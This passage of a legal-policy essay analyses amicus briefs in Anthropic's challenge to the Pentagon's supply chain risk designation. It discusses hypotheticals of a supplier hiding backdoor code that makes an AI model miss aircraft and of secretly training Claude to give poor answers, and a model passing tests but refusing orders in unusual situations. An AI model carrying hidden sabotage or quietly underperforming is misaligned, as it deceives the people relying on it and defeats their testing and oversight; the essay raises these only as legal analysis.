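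Endrias and Rozenshtein also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to use a power of vast economic or political importance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a law letting the president "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exemption for national security statutes, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The comparison is also weak because tariffs affect the whole economy, whereas the designation directly affects one company and its customers.

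Their argument was stronger against Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are Pentagon contractors and also supply Anthropic's computing, so his post, read literally, would have cut the company off from the servers it runs on. Congress has passed a boycott of comparable reach, but in a separate law, Section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which bars agencies from contracting with companies that rely on Huawei or ZTE equipment. R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* lists Huawei and ZTE as targets of earlier supply chain designations, but Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one publicly reported use of either supply chain statute, the order against Acronis. The government later conceded that Hegseth's sentence had no legal effect, which removed much of this dispute.

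### A backdoor, an off switch and a published rule

Suppose the Army buys an AI model that helps detect incoming aircraft. The table applies Rozenshtein's reading to three things the supplier might do.

| What the supplier does | Is it sabotage or something similar? | Does the statute cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hides code that makes the model miss certain aircraft | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps the ability to switch the model off remotely | Not by itself | Only if there is evidence that the supplier may use the switch to harm the Army |
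| Publishes a rule against one use of the model, which the Army accepts in the contract | No | No |

Congress had backdoors in mind when it wrote the statute, and nobody in the case disputes that officials may act against one. But an American supplier could also hide such code, out of malice or for money, and Congress presumably would have wanted the Pentagon to be able to respond. This is a problem for the view that the statute covers only foreign companies. Rozenshtein's argument is therefore stronger when it relies on hostile intent rather than nationality.

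A supplier's ability to shut off its software is much harder to classify. Any company that runs software on its own servers can cut off a customer, and most contracts let it do so if the customer stops paying. If that ability alone were a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could designate nearly every cloud provider it uses. But both statutes refer to what someone "may" do, so officials do not have to wait for an attack. They could plausibly designate a supplier that had threatened to cut off the Army mid-operation to force a policy change. The decision would have to depend on evidence of the supplier's intentions.

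The published rule seems to fall outside the statute, because the supplier has added nothing to the model without the Army's knowledge and the Army can refuse the contract. The rule may still be a serious nuisance, since commanders who discover during a war that they need the forbidden use will have to break the contract, renegotiate it or find another product. That is a good reason not to buy the model, but it doesn't make the rule an act of sabotage by the supplier.

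Anthropic's two restrictions look most like the published rule. Anthropic also had no off switch on classified systems. To meet the definition, the government had to show that the company might do more than state its terms.

### Why the government saw Anthropic as a danger

In a 40-page filing to Lin on 17 March, the government said that letting Anthropic keep its access to the Pentagon's "warfighting infrastructure would introduce unacceptable risk" and that AI systems are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Gold's CNN report *Former judges side with Anthropic* quotes another passage, in which the government attributed the designation to concern about the company's "potential future conduct".

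Because the government alleged a future risk, it did not have to show that Anthropic had already sabotaged anything. It argued that a company which had put its own judgement above the military's in negotiations might do the same during a war, and that the military could not depend on such a company. Its later arguments were more specific. At the D.C. Circuit hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto". She added that the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government repeated the concern before Lin in July, when, according to Lawfare, it said that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private morality could endanger troops and civilians.

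Hidden restrictions would make Anthropic's case much more like the backdoor than like the published rule. If Anthropic secretly trained Claude to give poor answers about autonomous weapons, it would have introduced a function the Pentagon did not want or know about, which would arguably be sabotage even if the company's motives were humane. So the government did have a theory that fit the words of the statutes.

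The evidence for the Pentagon's argument was weak. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission and did not want to second-guess operational decisions. The Pentagon could also test a new version before installing it. Neither point completely removes the risk, because AI models are opaque even to their developers. A model could pass the Pentagon's tests and still refuse an order in an unusual situation.

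But that problem exists with every AI supplier. OpenAI's control over its cloud and filters arguably gives it more power to interfere during a war than Anthropic had on classified systems, yet the Pentagon accepted that arrangement. If the Pentagon did not treat the two companies differently because of their technical ability to interfere, it must have done so because it trusted one and not the other. In July, the government itself cited its distrust of Anthropic. The source of that distrust then mattered a great deal, because Michael's memorandum had based it partly on the company's bargaining position and its statements to the press.

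Endrias and Rozenshtein agreed with the government that a supplier with sole control over what the military may do with its product is a "single point of failure", but they doubted that officials could show that excluding Anthropic was necessary for national security, as Section 3252 requires. Anthropic said its restrictions had not affected a single government mission. Hegseth was willing to keep Claude on military networks for six more months. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report they cite, American forces used Claude in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban.

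The government has a reasonable answer to some of this. A military may have to keep using a supplier it distrusts until it finds a replacement, and six months of closely monitored use is less risky than years of dependence. This explains the delay better than it explains Hegseth's earlier threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

### A former Trump adviser joins the case for Anthropic

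In a more cautious brief, the Foundation for American Innovation and its co-signers said the Pentagon's power over supply chains "deserves serious respect" and asked the D.C. Circuit to preserve it. But Congress had attached conditions to that power, and the group argued that the record did not show Hegseth had met them.

The group listed four conditions for using Section 4713. Officials must consult and make a recommendation, the company must receive notice and a chance to respond, the Secretary must put specific findings in writing, and he must notify Congress. A court can check each one without deciding how dangerous Claude is. If the Pentagon had failed to meet one, the group said, the designation was illegal and Anthropic was certain to win.

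The group put most weight on the required finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. This requirement suggests that Congress did not want exclusion to be the first resort. Anthropic's D.C. Circuit brief discussed alternatives, including ordinary procurement tools such as stop-work orders and contract termination, as well as narrower restrictions and operational controls. The company had also offered to help move the Pentagon to a new supplier. *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026), by Alex Irpan, who signed the OpenAI and Google employees' brief, quotes Ball's view that the rational response was to cancel the contract.

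Hegseth could argue that he needed a wider measure to keep Claude out of other contractors' products, but he would still have had to explain why a narrower order covering the most sensitive systems would not have been enough.

The group also noted that Section 4713 does not let officials treat foreign ownership alone as proof of a risk. It inferred that Congress wanted evidence of technical danger, not guesses based on who owns a company. That reading is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the law covers only foreign companies, since it implies that American ownership alone should not exempt a company either.

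When the group first filed, on 12 March, Anthropic had received the Pentagon's notice but not Hegseth's written determination, which arrived on 19 March. The group could therefore fairly say that the record showed no proper findings. It suggested that the judges at least make the Pentagon hand over the documents it had relied on at the time, privately if necessary. Once the determination arrived, Anthropic had to attack the quality of the findings rather than their absence. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not qualified for the exception that lets an agency postpone notice in an emergency.

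On 19 March, the government opposed suspending the designation, arguing that it was limited in scope and that Anthropic's request was premature (Lyskawa, 2026, *DOD Calls Anthropic's Supply Chain Risk Case Premature*). In its main brief in May, the government defended the decision itself, arguing that Hegseth had acted well within his statutory discretion, as summarised in Law360's *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*.

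The signers' politics matter because the White House had presented the dispute as political. Gold quotes White House spokesperson Liz Huston calling Anthropic "a radical left, woke company". That description would be hard to apply to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, or to Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI. An anonymous study, *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation*, quotes Ball calling the broad version of the designation "almost surely illegal" and "a psychotic power grab".

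Other signers had different political backgrounds. Saif Khan worked on technology policy in the Biden administration. Michael Sobolik, a China hawk and former aide to the Republican senator Ted Cruz, and Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman, who founded a progressive campaign group, both joined in April. People with such different views are unlikely to share a political motive for helping Anthropic. They had reasons to want a strong Pentagon, or at least a strong American position against China, but still thought this designation went too far. Most of them are not lawyers, however, and their agreement does not make the legal argument correct.

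### Did the designation make the military stronger or weaker?

The retired officers and former service secretaries challenged the government on military readiness. They included former secretaries of the Navy and Air Force. Newsday (2026) also names Michael Hayden, a retired Air Force general and former CIA director, and Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral who led the federal response to Hurricane Katrina.

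They first argued that a military "grounded in the rule of law is weakened, not strengthened" when the government acts without a legal basis, as quoted by Lima-Strong and Hendrix. They called the designation of an American company an extraordinary step that needed firm legal support, and said that the civilian leadership had misused a security power for "retribution". In April the former secretaries added that the designation undermined public confidence that the military obeys the law, according to MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026).

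The former secretaries had a particular reason to be heard on this question because service secretaries can also use Section 3252, and any of them who held office after Congress created the power could have done so. They knew how senior officials are supposed to treat such a power, but not what classified evidence Hegseth had seen.

The military buys much of its best technology from commercial companies that could choose to sell elsewhere. The officers' practical argument was that the designation put those partnerships at risk and could leave service members without "the latest, most effective technology". The technology trade associations made a similar prediction, but they were speaking for companies that want government contracts on good terms, while the officers were speaking for the buyer.

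The government also made a claim about readiness. It worried that a commander might urgently need an AI model and find that the supplier had restricted it. The officers were concerned with which companies would still be selling to the Pentagon in five or ten years. Both could be right, because removing Anthropic might reduce the immediate risk while making other suppliers more wary. Under the statutes, the only question was whether Anthropic posed a risk of sabotage or manipulation, which the officers' forecast did not directly address. The forecast was more useful for the public interest test in California.

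The America First Policy Institute's brief supported the government on this point. O'Neill, the institute's chief legal affairs officer, said that a company that builds world-changing technology and sells it for defence can't then claim the right to decide when the country may use it. That principle, which many people would accept, does not explain how refusing a sale becomes sabotage.

### Was national security the real reason?

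The former national security officials argued that the Pentagon's stated reason was false, calling the designation "purely pretextual." They wrote, "This is punishment, not agency process." Several members of the Society for the Rule of Law who had held senior posts under Republican presidents signed the brief. The society's list of signatories includes Peter Keisler and Stuart Gerson, who had each served as acting attorney general, and John Bellinger, the State Department's top lawyer under George W. Bush.

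Deference was their main obstacle. A judge who defers to an official accepts the official's reasonable judgement even if the judge might have decided differently. Courts defer heavily on national security because officials have intelligence and experience that judges lack. Two Supreme Court decisions show how far courts defer when there are signs that an official had another motive.

In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travellers from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. Trump had made hostile statements about Muslims, but the majority accepted the government's security reason for the policy as plausible. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court stopped the government from adding a citizenship question to the census. The Commerce Secretary said he wanted the data to enforce voting rights law, but the Court found this explanation contrived.

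The former officials relied on the census decision. The comparison has force because Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" when he announced the designation, and a technical finding about sabotage does not require such language. Endrias and Rozenshtein had pointed to the same statements and the same decision. But the census case did not involve national security, and the government could argue that the travel ban case was a closer match. It could also argue that a Secretary who is furious with a supplier may still have a genuine security concern about what the supplier will do next.

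Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* tries to reconcile the two decisions. As its title suggests, the idea is that courts should defer to officials who are really using their expertise, but not to those using it as a cover for something else. A judge could then examine how the Pentagon reached its decision. The former officials said that the Pentagon had not met the statute's conditions, followed its procedures or considered the policy trade-offs. If they were right, there was little expert judgement to defer to. They could recognise a normal security process because they had run them, although, like the officers, they were judging this one from outside.

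The officials made a weaker argument from the constitutional ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person without a trial. Their California brief said the ban made the administration's actions unlawful whatever the supply chain statutes allowed. But the clause restricts legislatures, and Congress had not passed a law against Anthropic. The officials were relying on the clause's underlying principle, that punishment requires a judicial process, but a judge could reach the same result more easily through due process.

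The former national security officials returned to the argument about pretext in California in June. MLex's *Anthropic risk designation 'punishment,' former national security officials say* (2026) quotes them as saying that Anthropic may configure its products "as it sees fit for lawful uses" and that the Pentagon may refuse to buy them. On that view, both sides had been free to walk away. The Pentagon needed a reason to go further, and the officials could not find one.

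### Who decides what the law allows?

The 149 former judges, appointed by presidents and governors of both parties, addressed the argument that courts should leave the matter to the Pentagon. They told the D.C. Circuit that invoking national security "does not displace the ordinary rules" of interpreting statutes and reviewing agencies, as quoted in MLex's *US judges back Anthropic in challenge to risk designation* (2026). Their law firm, Gibson Dunn, said there is no "national security" exception to judicial review.

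The former judges described the court's task as a "familiar judicial exercise", a phrase from *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012). In that case, the Supreme Court told judges to decide a dispute over a passport law even though it touched on the status of Jerusalem. The former judges thought Anthropic's case was easier. Above the Law's *Former Judges Practically Begging D.C. Circuit To Do The Right Thing* (2026) quotes them calling it "a straightforward challenge to unlawful agency action".

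The former judges' position was strongest on what the statute meant and what steps it required. The meaning of "sabotage" is a question of law, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision judges have had to answer such questions themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. A judge can also check whether the Pentagon gave proper notice. The government's position was strongest where it could present the dispute as one about predicting risk, such as whether Anthropic might tamper with Claude, because judges have good reason to be cautious about overruling the Pentagon on such predictions.

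In 2021 a federal court in Washington blocked the Pentagon from listing two Chinese companies, Luokung and Xiaomi, as Chinese military companies. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite those rulings as precedent for Anthropic. The rulings show that courts can review a Pentagon security label, even when the company is Chinese. They are less useful for predicting who should win, because the Pentagon had given no basis for its Luokung decision, as Endrias and Rozenshtein describe it, but had at least written a memorandum explaining its decision on Anthropic.

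The government could not easily argue that judges had no role under Section 4713, since Congress had told the D.C. Circuit when to strike down a designation. Section 3252, however, has a clause that bars review in any federal court when the Pentagon limits disclosure of its decision for security reasons. Endrias and Rozenshtein saw several reasons the clause might not block review. It may protect only the decision to keep information secret, it may not cover actions outside the statute, and it does not mention constitutional claims. Hegseth had also announced his reasons publicly, which made secrecy hard to claim.

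The former judges and the government disagreed even about what Anthropic wanted, and the judges described its two suits accurately. In its 17 March filing, the government told Lin that the company was trying "to force the government to continue to use its products". On the same day, the judges told the D.C. Circuit that nobody was trying to make the Pentagon keep Anthropic as a contractor, and that the company asked only "that it not be punished on its way out the door".

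## Did the government punish Anthropic for its views?

The free-speech and civil-liberties groups argued that the government punished Anthropic for its views. They had unusually direct evidence, because Hegseth and Michael both complained about Anthropic's public statements while justifying the designation. The government replied that it was worried about Anthropic's future conduct and that refusing a contract term is not speech. Some groups also made a weaker claim, that the Pentagon had tried to force Anthropic to change what Claude says.

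Two other briefs dealt mainly with the morality and legality of military AI. Catholic scholars defended Anthropic's two restrictions, and human-rights groups argued that the military was already using Claude unlawfully.

### What a retaliation claim requires

The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for protected speech, even by means that would otherwise be legal. In its main D.C. Circuit brief, Anthropic listed three things it had to show:

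1. It engaged in speech or conduct that the First Amendment protects.
2. The government did something that would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again.
3. The protected speech caused the government's action.

The second requirement was the easiest to meet, because judges set a low bar. Anthropic cited a decision suggesting that even failing to hold a birthday party for a public employee could count as retaliation. A public finding that a company endangers national security is worse. Some supporters still exaggerated the designation's reach. The Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* describes it as barring federal contractors from working with Anthropic "in any capacity". Hegseth tried to impose something like that on military contractors in his post, but the designation itself did not.

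Anthropic could also point to plenty of speech that the First Amendment protects, whether or not the views expressed were right. It had published essays on AI safety and taken sides on state and federal bills, and Amodei had publicly explained why he refused the Pentagon's terms.

For the third element, the free-speech group FIRE and its four partners, among them the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, relied on the officials' own words. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) quotes Hegseth's announcement, in which he attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideological whims". The day before, Michael had called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex" on social media. In his formal memorandum, Michael then complained that Anthropic had chosen to "publicly spat" with the Pentagon. The memorandum is the most damaging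 of these statements because it is supposed to record the reasons for a decision, whereas officials may just lose their tempers online.

### Was it the speech or the refusal?

In its March filing to Lin, the government said its concerns about Anthropic's future conduct were "unrelated to Anthropic's speech" and that nobody had tried to restrict what the company expressed, the Washington Examiner reported. The government also argued that refusing a contract term is conduct, not protected speech, according to The Deep Dive's *DOJ Responds to Anthropic in Pentagon Lawsuit, Calls Blacklist ‘Lawful and Reasonable’*.

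The timing gives some support to the government's position. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and said Anthropic could avoid it by accepting "all lawful uses". If Amodei had refused in a private letter, Hegseth would presumably have carried out the threat anyway. If Amodei had signed but kept criticising military AI in public, Anthropic would probably have avoided the designation. This suggests that the refusal triggered the designation and that the publicity was secondary.

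Anthropic answered that its negotiating position was speech. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Supreme Court treated a union's positions in bargaining with a government as speech, often on matters of public concern. Anthropic argued that a company is likewise speaking when it tells the Pentagon that AI is too unreliable for a particular use. It added that even if its refusal was conduct, it was meant to convey a message, and that Hegseth's complaint about "rhetoric" showed he had understood that message.

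*Janus* only partly helps Anthropic, because the case was about whether a state could make workers pay for a union's speech, not how a government may respond to a bargaining position it dislikes. A government can reject a union's demands. Nearly every refusal in business also expresses some opinion. A supplier that won't lower its price is expressing a view of its product's worth, but few people would call that protected speech. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking the judges to rule only on its own negotiations, which concerned surveillance and war and involved a company founded to promote AI safety.

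Anthropic had a better argument about the scale of the government's response. Like the OpenAI and Google employees, it pointed out that its refusal would explain cancelling a contract but not labelling the company a security risk. The government justified the label with its theory about sabotage, but Michael had based that theory partly on what Anthropic told the press.

Officials may use a company's words as evidence of what it will do. A supplier that publicly threatened to disable its software during a war would give them good reason to act. But in a statement of 26 February, which FIRE quoted, Amodei pledged to help move the Pentagon to another provider without disrupting military operations.

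### May an agency choose its suppliers?

Everyone accepted that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose what it buys, but the groups disagreed about the limits of that freedom. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, conceded the most. It said in its June brief that an agency "necessarily must" consider the ethical limits a seller places on a product, and that the Pentagon could therefore have ended its contract with Anthropic.

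The foundation objected that the punishment extended to government work unrelated to the dispute. It relied on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits the government's power to use benefits such as contracts to control speech. The government may decide what a programme it funds should do, but may not use the money to control the recipient's speech outside that programme. In 2013 the Supreme Court applied this rule to groups that received American money to fight HIV/AIDS, and held that Congress could not make them adopt a policy opposing prostitution.

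The foundation noted that Energy, Treasury, State, and Health and Human Services had announced that they would stop using Anthropic's products. If the Department of Energy used Claude to summarise grant applications, for example, neither of Anthropic's restrictions would affect that work. Dropping Claude because Anthropic won't allow it in autonomous weapons would penalise the company for its position without improving the grant programme.

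This is a strong argument against Trump's order to all federal agencies. It is weaker against the Section 3252 designation, because that covers the Pentagon's own national security systems, where the two restrictions could matter.

The foundation also warned that taxpayers would pay more for worse products if Anthropic could not compete for contracts. It cited the company's evidence that banks, a grocery chain and a drug company had become reluctant to work with Anthropic. Losing a leading bidder could raise prices, but the foundation did not estimate by how much. It also argued, on constitutional grounds, that if "adversary" in Section 3252 could mean anyone on the other side of a contract negotiation, Congress would have given the Pentagon a power with no real standard to limit it.

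FIRE and its partners conceded less,
calling even the decision to stop buying from Anthropic "highly suspect" in a footnote because of its apparent motive. They cited *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can protect contractors from having their government contracts ended because of their speech. Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and had criticised its officials.

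The comparison is awkward because Anthropic's views kept the Pentagon from getting Claude on the terms it wanted, while Umbehr's opinions did not affect how he collected rubbish. The footnote also made a broader claim than Anthropic did, since Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could permissibly have walked away from the contract.

### Why the ACLU wrote about surveillance

In contractor cases like Umbehr's, judges weigh the contractor's interest in speaking on matters of public concern against the government's interests as a buyer. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology gave the D.C. Circuit reasons to value Anthropic's speech highly. The brief attached to the ACLU's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) mostly explains why a promise to use AI lawfully would do little to protect Americans from surveillance. It leaves autonomous weapons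 aside and does not claim that Claude's output is speech.

Agencies can buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had bought location data from American smartphones for two and a half years, and its analysts needed only internal approval to search it. The military also bought data from a company whose code was in Muslim prayer and dating apps. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what agencies can demand from communications providers, but it doesn't cover data brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of a suspect's phone location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers that ruling "narrow" and does not think it applies to data that anyone can buy.

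The government has also secretly interpreted surveillance laws very broadly. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of almost every phone call in the United States under a law that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation. Officials had decided that all the records qualified because a few might later be useful. An "all lawful uses" term would leave similar judgements about AI to the executive branch, and the public might not learn of them for years.

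The ACLU gave much more legal detail than the OpenAI and Google employees did. That detail doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to use Claude this way, but it makes Michael's description of Anthropic's public stance as "brand-building" less convincing, because the company was pointing out a real gap in the law.

The two groups did not fully endorse Anthropic's position. In a footnote, they cited reports that the company had not objected to Claude being used on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' messages gathered without a warrant. They said this raised "important questions" about what Anthropic meant by mass domestic surveillance.

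### Was it part of a wider campaign?

The American Federation of Government Employees told Lin that the case was "the latest chapter" in a campaign by the administration to punish its opponents. The union listed labour unions, law firms, individuals and universities as earlier targets, Lima-Strong and Hendrix reported. It gave other examples in which it considered the administration's national security reasons "hollow", and warned that the designation would inhibit people throughout the AI industry. The union had a stake in the argument because it had sued Trump in 2025 for using a national security exception to end collective bargaining at many agencies.

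FIRE and its partners described a similar pattern, citing the administration's treatment of Harvard and of an app that reports sightings of immigration officers. In April 2026, a federal judge in Illinois found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by pressuring others to stop hosting the app's creators.

The law firm cases are a closer match to Anthropic's, because Trump had used executive orders to punish firms for their clients and causes. Several judges had ruled for the firms, including WilmerHale, which represented Anthropic, and Perkins Coie, which wrote FIRE's brief. The government had appealed.

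A pattern like this can make an innocent explanation less likely, but it can't establish why Hegseth designated Anthropic, because different officials took the other actions and gave different reasons. Anthropic also had better evidence of motive in its own case. The union's examples were more useful as a reason for Lin to examine the national security explanation closely.

### Is Claude's output Anthropic's speech?

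FIRE and its partners also claimed that the Pentagon had tried to compel Anthropic to speak. They reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic's staff choose Claude's training data and train it on a written set of principles, which the company calls a constitution. They also train it to refuse some requests.
2. These choices express the company's values, much as a newspaper's choice of articles does. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media platform's choices about which posts to show can be expression.
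3. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove limits on Claude, which would make it produce analyses that Anthropic does not want to produce.
4. The government may not make people express what they do not believe. In 1943, the Supreme Court used that principle to stop schools from forcing pupils to salute the flag.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued that requiring a company to rewrite its code to remove guardrails compels different expression.

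The second step is the weakest. In *Moody*, the majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an AI model. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

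Claude's military work makes the comparison with a newspaper even harder to defend. An editor sees articles before printing them, but Anthropic can't see what Claude writes on classified systems. If Claude tells an analyst that two phones probably belong to the same man, nobody would take that as Anthropic's opinion. In FIRE's own example of what the Pentagon might want, Claude selects targets and launches missiles without human involvement, and a missile strike is not speech.

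Anthropic's choices about how to design Claude have a better claim to protection than Claude's individual answers. The company's published constitution is plainly speech, and training a model to follow it could be expressive too. A judge could accept this argument without treating every answer as a statement by Anthropic.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon was demanding changes to Claude itself. The two restrictions were contract terms, and deleting them would have changed what the military was allowed to do with Claude, but not necessarily the model. FIRE and its partners read Hegseth's call for a "more patriotic service" as a demand that Claude adopt different values. But he used the phrase when announcing that the Pentagon would switch to another provider, and their brief identifies no specific request to retrain Claude.

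Anthropic was also able to refuse, and it did. The designation made refusing very expensive, but the retaliation claim already covers that punishment. Hegseth raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply an unrestricted Claude, which would have been much closer to compelled speech, but he did not pursue it.

The compelled-speech theory would also matter far beyond this case, because if a model's answers were its developer's speech, companies could use the First Amendment to challenge laws requiring chatbots to give warnings or refuse dangerous requests. A judge who found retaliation would not need to decide whether those answers are the developer's speech. Anthropic's own First Amendment argument in the D.C. Circuit was only about retaliation.

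| Filer | Speech it relied on | Must Claude's output or design be speech? | Could the Pentagon stop buying Claude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the D.C. Circuit | Public advocacy and negotiations | No | Yes |
| FIRE and partners | Public advocacy and Claude's design | Yes for compelled speech, no for retaliation | Doubtful if the motive was retaliation |
| ACLU and Center for Democracy & Technology | Public advocacy on surveillance | No | They did not object to that |
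| Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation | Public statements about the limits of AI | No | Yes |

### Why Catholic theologians defended the restrictions

In a March brief to the D.C. Circuit, fourteen Catholic scholars supported Anthropic's restrictions on both surveillance and weapons (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). They said they were writing as individuals, not for the Church, and were not endorsing Anthropic's wider plans for AI. They cited no court decisions. They argued that the restrictions fit a much older moral tradition and reflected "caution, not defiance".

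The scholars first objected to mass surveillance on grounds of human dignity. People share things in private because they trust one another, they argued, and a government that treats those exchanges as raw data damages their relationships. The scholars also relied on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest competent body should handle a decision. They argued that mass surveillance moves power from families, towns and states to a remote central authority that knows little about the people it judges.

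Human dignity does not depend on nationality, so the argument from dignity would seem to rule out mass surveillance of foreigners too, which Anthropic's restriction does not cover. The scholars did not press Anthropic on this.

The scholars disagreed with Anthropic more explicitly about weapons. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because current AI is unreliable, while the scholars opposed them even if they became "perfectly reliable". Catholic teaching on just war requires someone to judge whether an attack is proportionate to its military purpose and whether it spares civilians. The scholars argued that only a human can make these moral judgements, so a weapon that attacks without human judgement can never meet the conditions, however accurate it is.

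Someone who doesn't accept that premise could reply that a more accurate machine might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. The scholars would answer that accuracy can't replace moral responsibility. They still agreed with Anthropic about current technology, which they contrasted with Waymo's driverless cars. They said the company expects those cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers.

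### Was the military's use of Claude already unlawful?

The five human-rights groups that supported neither side thought Anthropic's restrictions were far too weak. In June, Tech Justice Law Project told Lin in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026) that the military was already using Claude unlawfully, even with humans still formally in charge. Claude was part of Maven Smart System, the military's targeting system. According to press reports, the system had used Claude to suggest and prioritise hundreds of targets in Iran.

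The groups' main argument was that careful checking would cancel out most of the speed AI adds to targeting, so a military can keep the full benefit only by skipping the checks. Before an attack, the laws of war require people to assess whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. AI can recommend targets in seconds, but a human may need much longer to check the evidence behind each one.

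The groups doubted that human approval would catch many errors. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when it is wrong, and they cited an experiment in which 39 of 40 participants followed faulty automated advice. Small error rates also matter when there are many targets. On 13 March the United States announced that it and Israel had together struck more than 15,000 targets in the first two weeks of the war. If AI had recommended all of them and been wrong 1% of the time, there would have been more than 150 mistaken targets.

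This is a serious challenge to Anthropic's restriction, which applies only when no human makes the decision. An officer who approves each target after a few seconds would satisfy it. But the groups overstated the conflict between speed and law. AI could save hours by sorting images or translating messages while leaving officers as much time as before for legal review.

Their evidence about Claude itself was also weak. They cited the bombing of an Iranian girls' school, which killed 175 people, but the reported cause was outdated targeting data, and Claude's part in the strike, if any, is not publicly known. They also cited a study in which leading models, including a version of Claude, used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated war games, but commanding a side in a game is very different from recommending targets to an officer.

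In their March brief, the groups accused Anthropic and the Pentagon of "already jointly committing war crimes", Lima-Strong and Hendrix reported. In June, they wrote more cautiously that Anthropic was "potentially facilitating" such crimes. The war crimes they listed include "wilful" killing, and proving that an officer acted wilfully is much harder than proving that the officer reviewed a target too quickly.

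The groups also thought Anthropic's surveillance restriction protected too few people. In the Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026), Maddy Batt of Tech Justice Law said the restriction would permit mass surveillance of non-citizens in the United States. Michael De Dora of Access Now said in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026) that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon gets to decide for itself what counts as lawful AI targeting.

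None of this would defeat Anthropic's retaliation claim, because the First Amendment protects companies even if their principles are inconsistent or inadequate. The groups asked Lin only to remind both sides that the laws of war bind them. Neither side had asked her to decide whether the strikes in Iran were legal.

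## What did the courts do with the amici's arguments?

Lin ruled for Anthropic twice, and in her final decision she cited two amicus briefs, one from the technology trade associations and one from the OpenAI and Google employees. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon twice, the second time by two votes to one. Rozenshtein and others had argued otherwise, but the majority held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk without hostile intent.

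Judges often reach the same conclusion as an amicus without relying on its brief, especially when the party it supports has made the same argument. A citation is better evidence that the brief influenced the decision, but a judge may cite a brief for a point they would have accepted anyway.

### Lin's injunction in March

On 26 March, two days after the hearing, Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The injunction restored the situation that existed before Trump's post of 27 February. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to another supplier.

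Microsoft had asked Lin to suspend the designation only for existing contracts and current uses, so contractors got more than it had requested. But she had no power over the separate Section 4713 designation, which still kept Claude out of their work for the Pentagon.

The government appealed on 2 April, but its failure to ask for an emergency stay later counted against it. In August, Lin refused to delay her final order even for a week, because the government had complied with the injunction for more than five months without identifying any harm.

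### Why the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasts Lin's 43-page ruling with the D.C. Circuit's four-page explanation, less than two weeks later, of why it would leave the Section 4713 designation in force. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) lists all twelve groups of amici by name and admits their briefs, but the judges' explanation cites none of them.

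The judges, Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, compared the harm each side would face while the case continued, without deciding who was right about the law. They said the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply chain risk, and that no earlier decision helped much in answering them.

The judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" on Anthropic's side. Amici had described much wider harm, including the OpenAI and Google employees, who warned that the designation would damage AI research across the country. The judges did not discuss such effects. They said Anthropic had not shown that its own speech had been chilled during the case, and they pointed to evidence that it had profited from the dispute. Amodei had told staff that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes" and that its app was second in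 the App Store.

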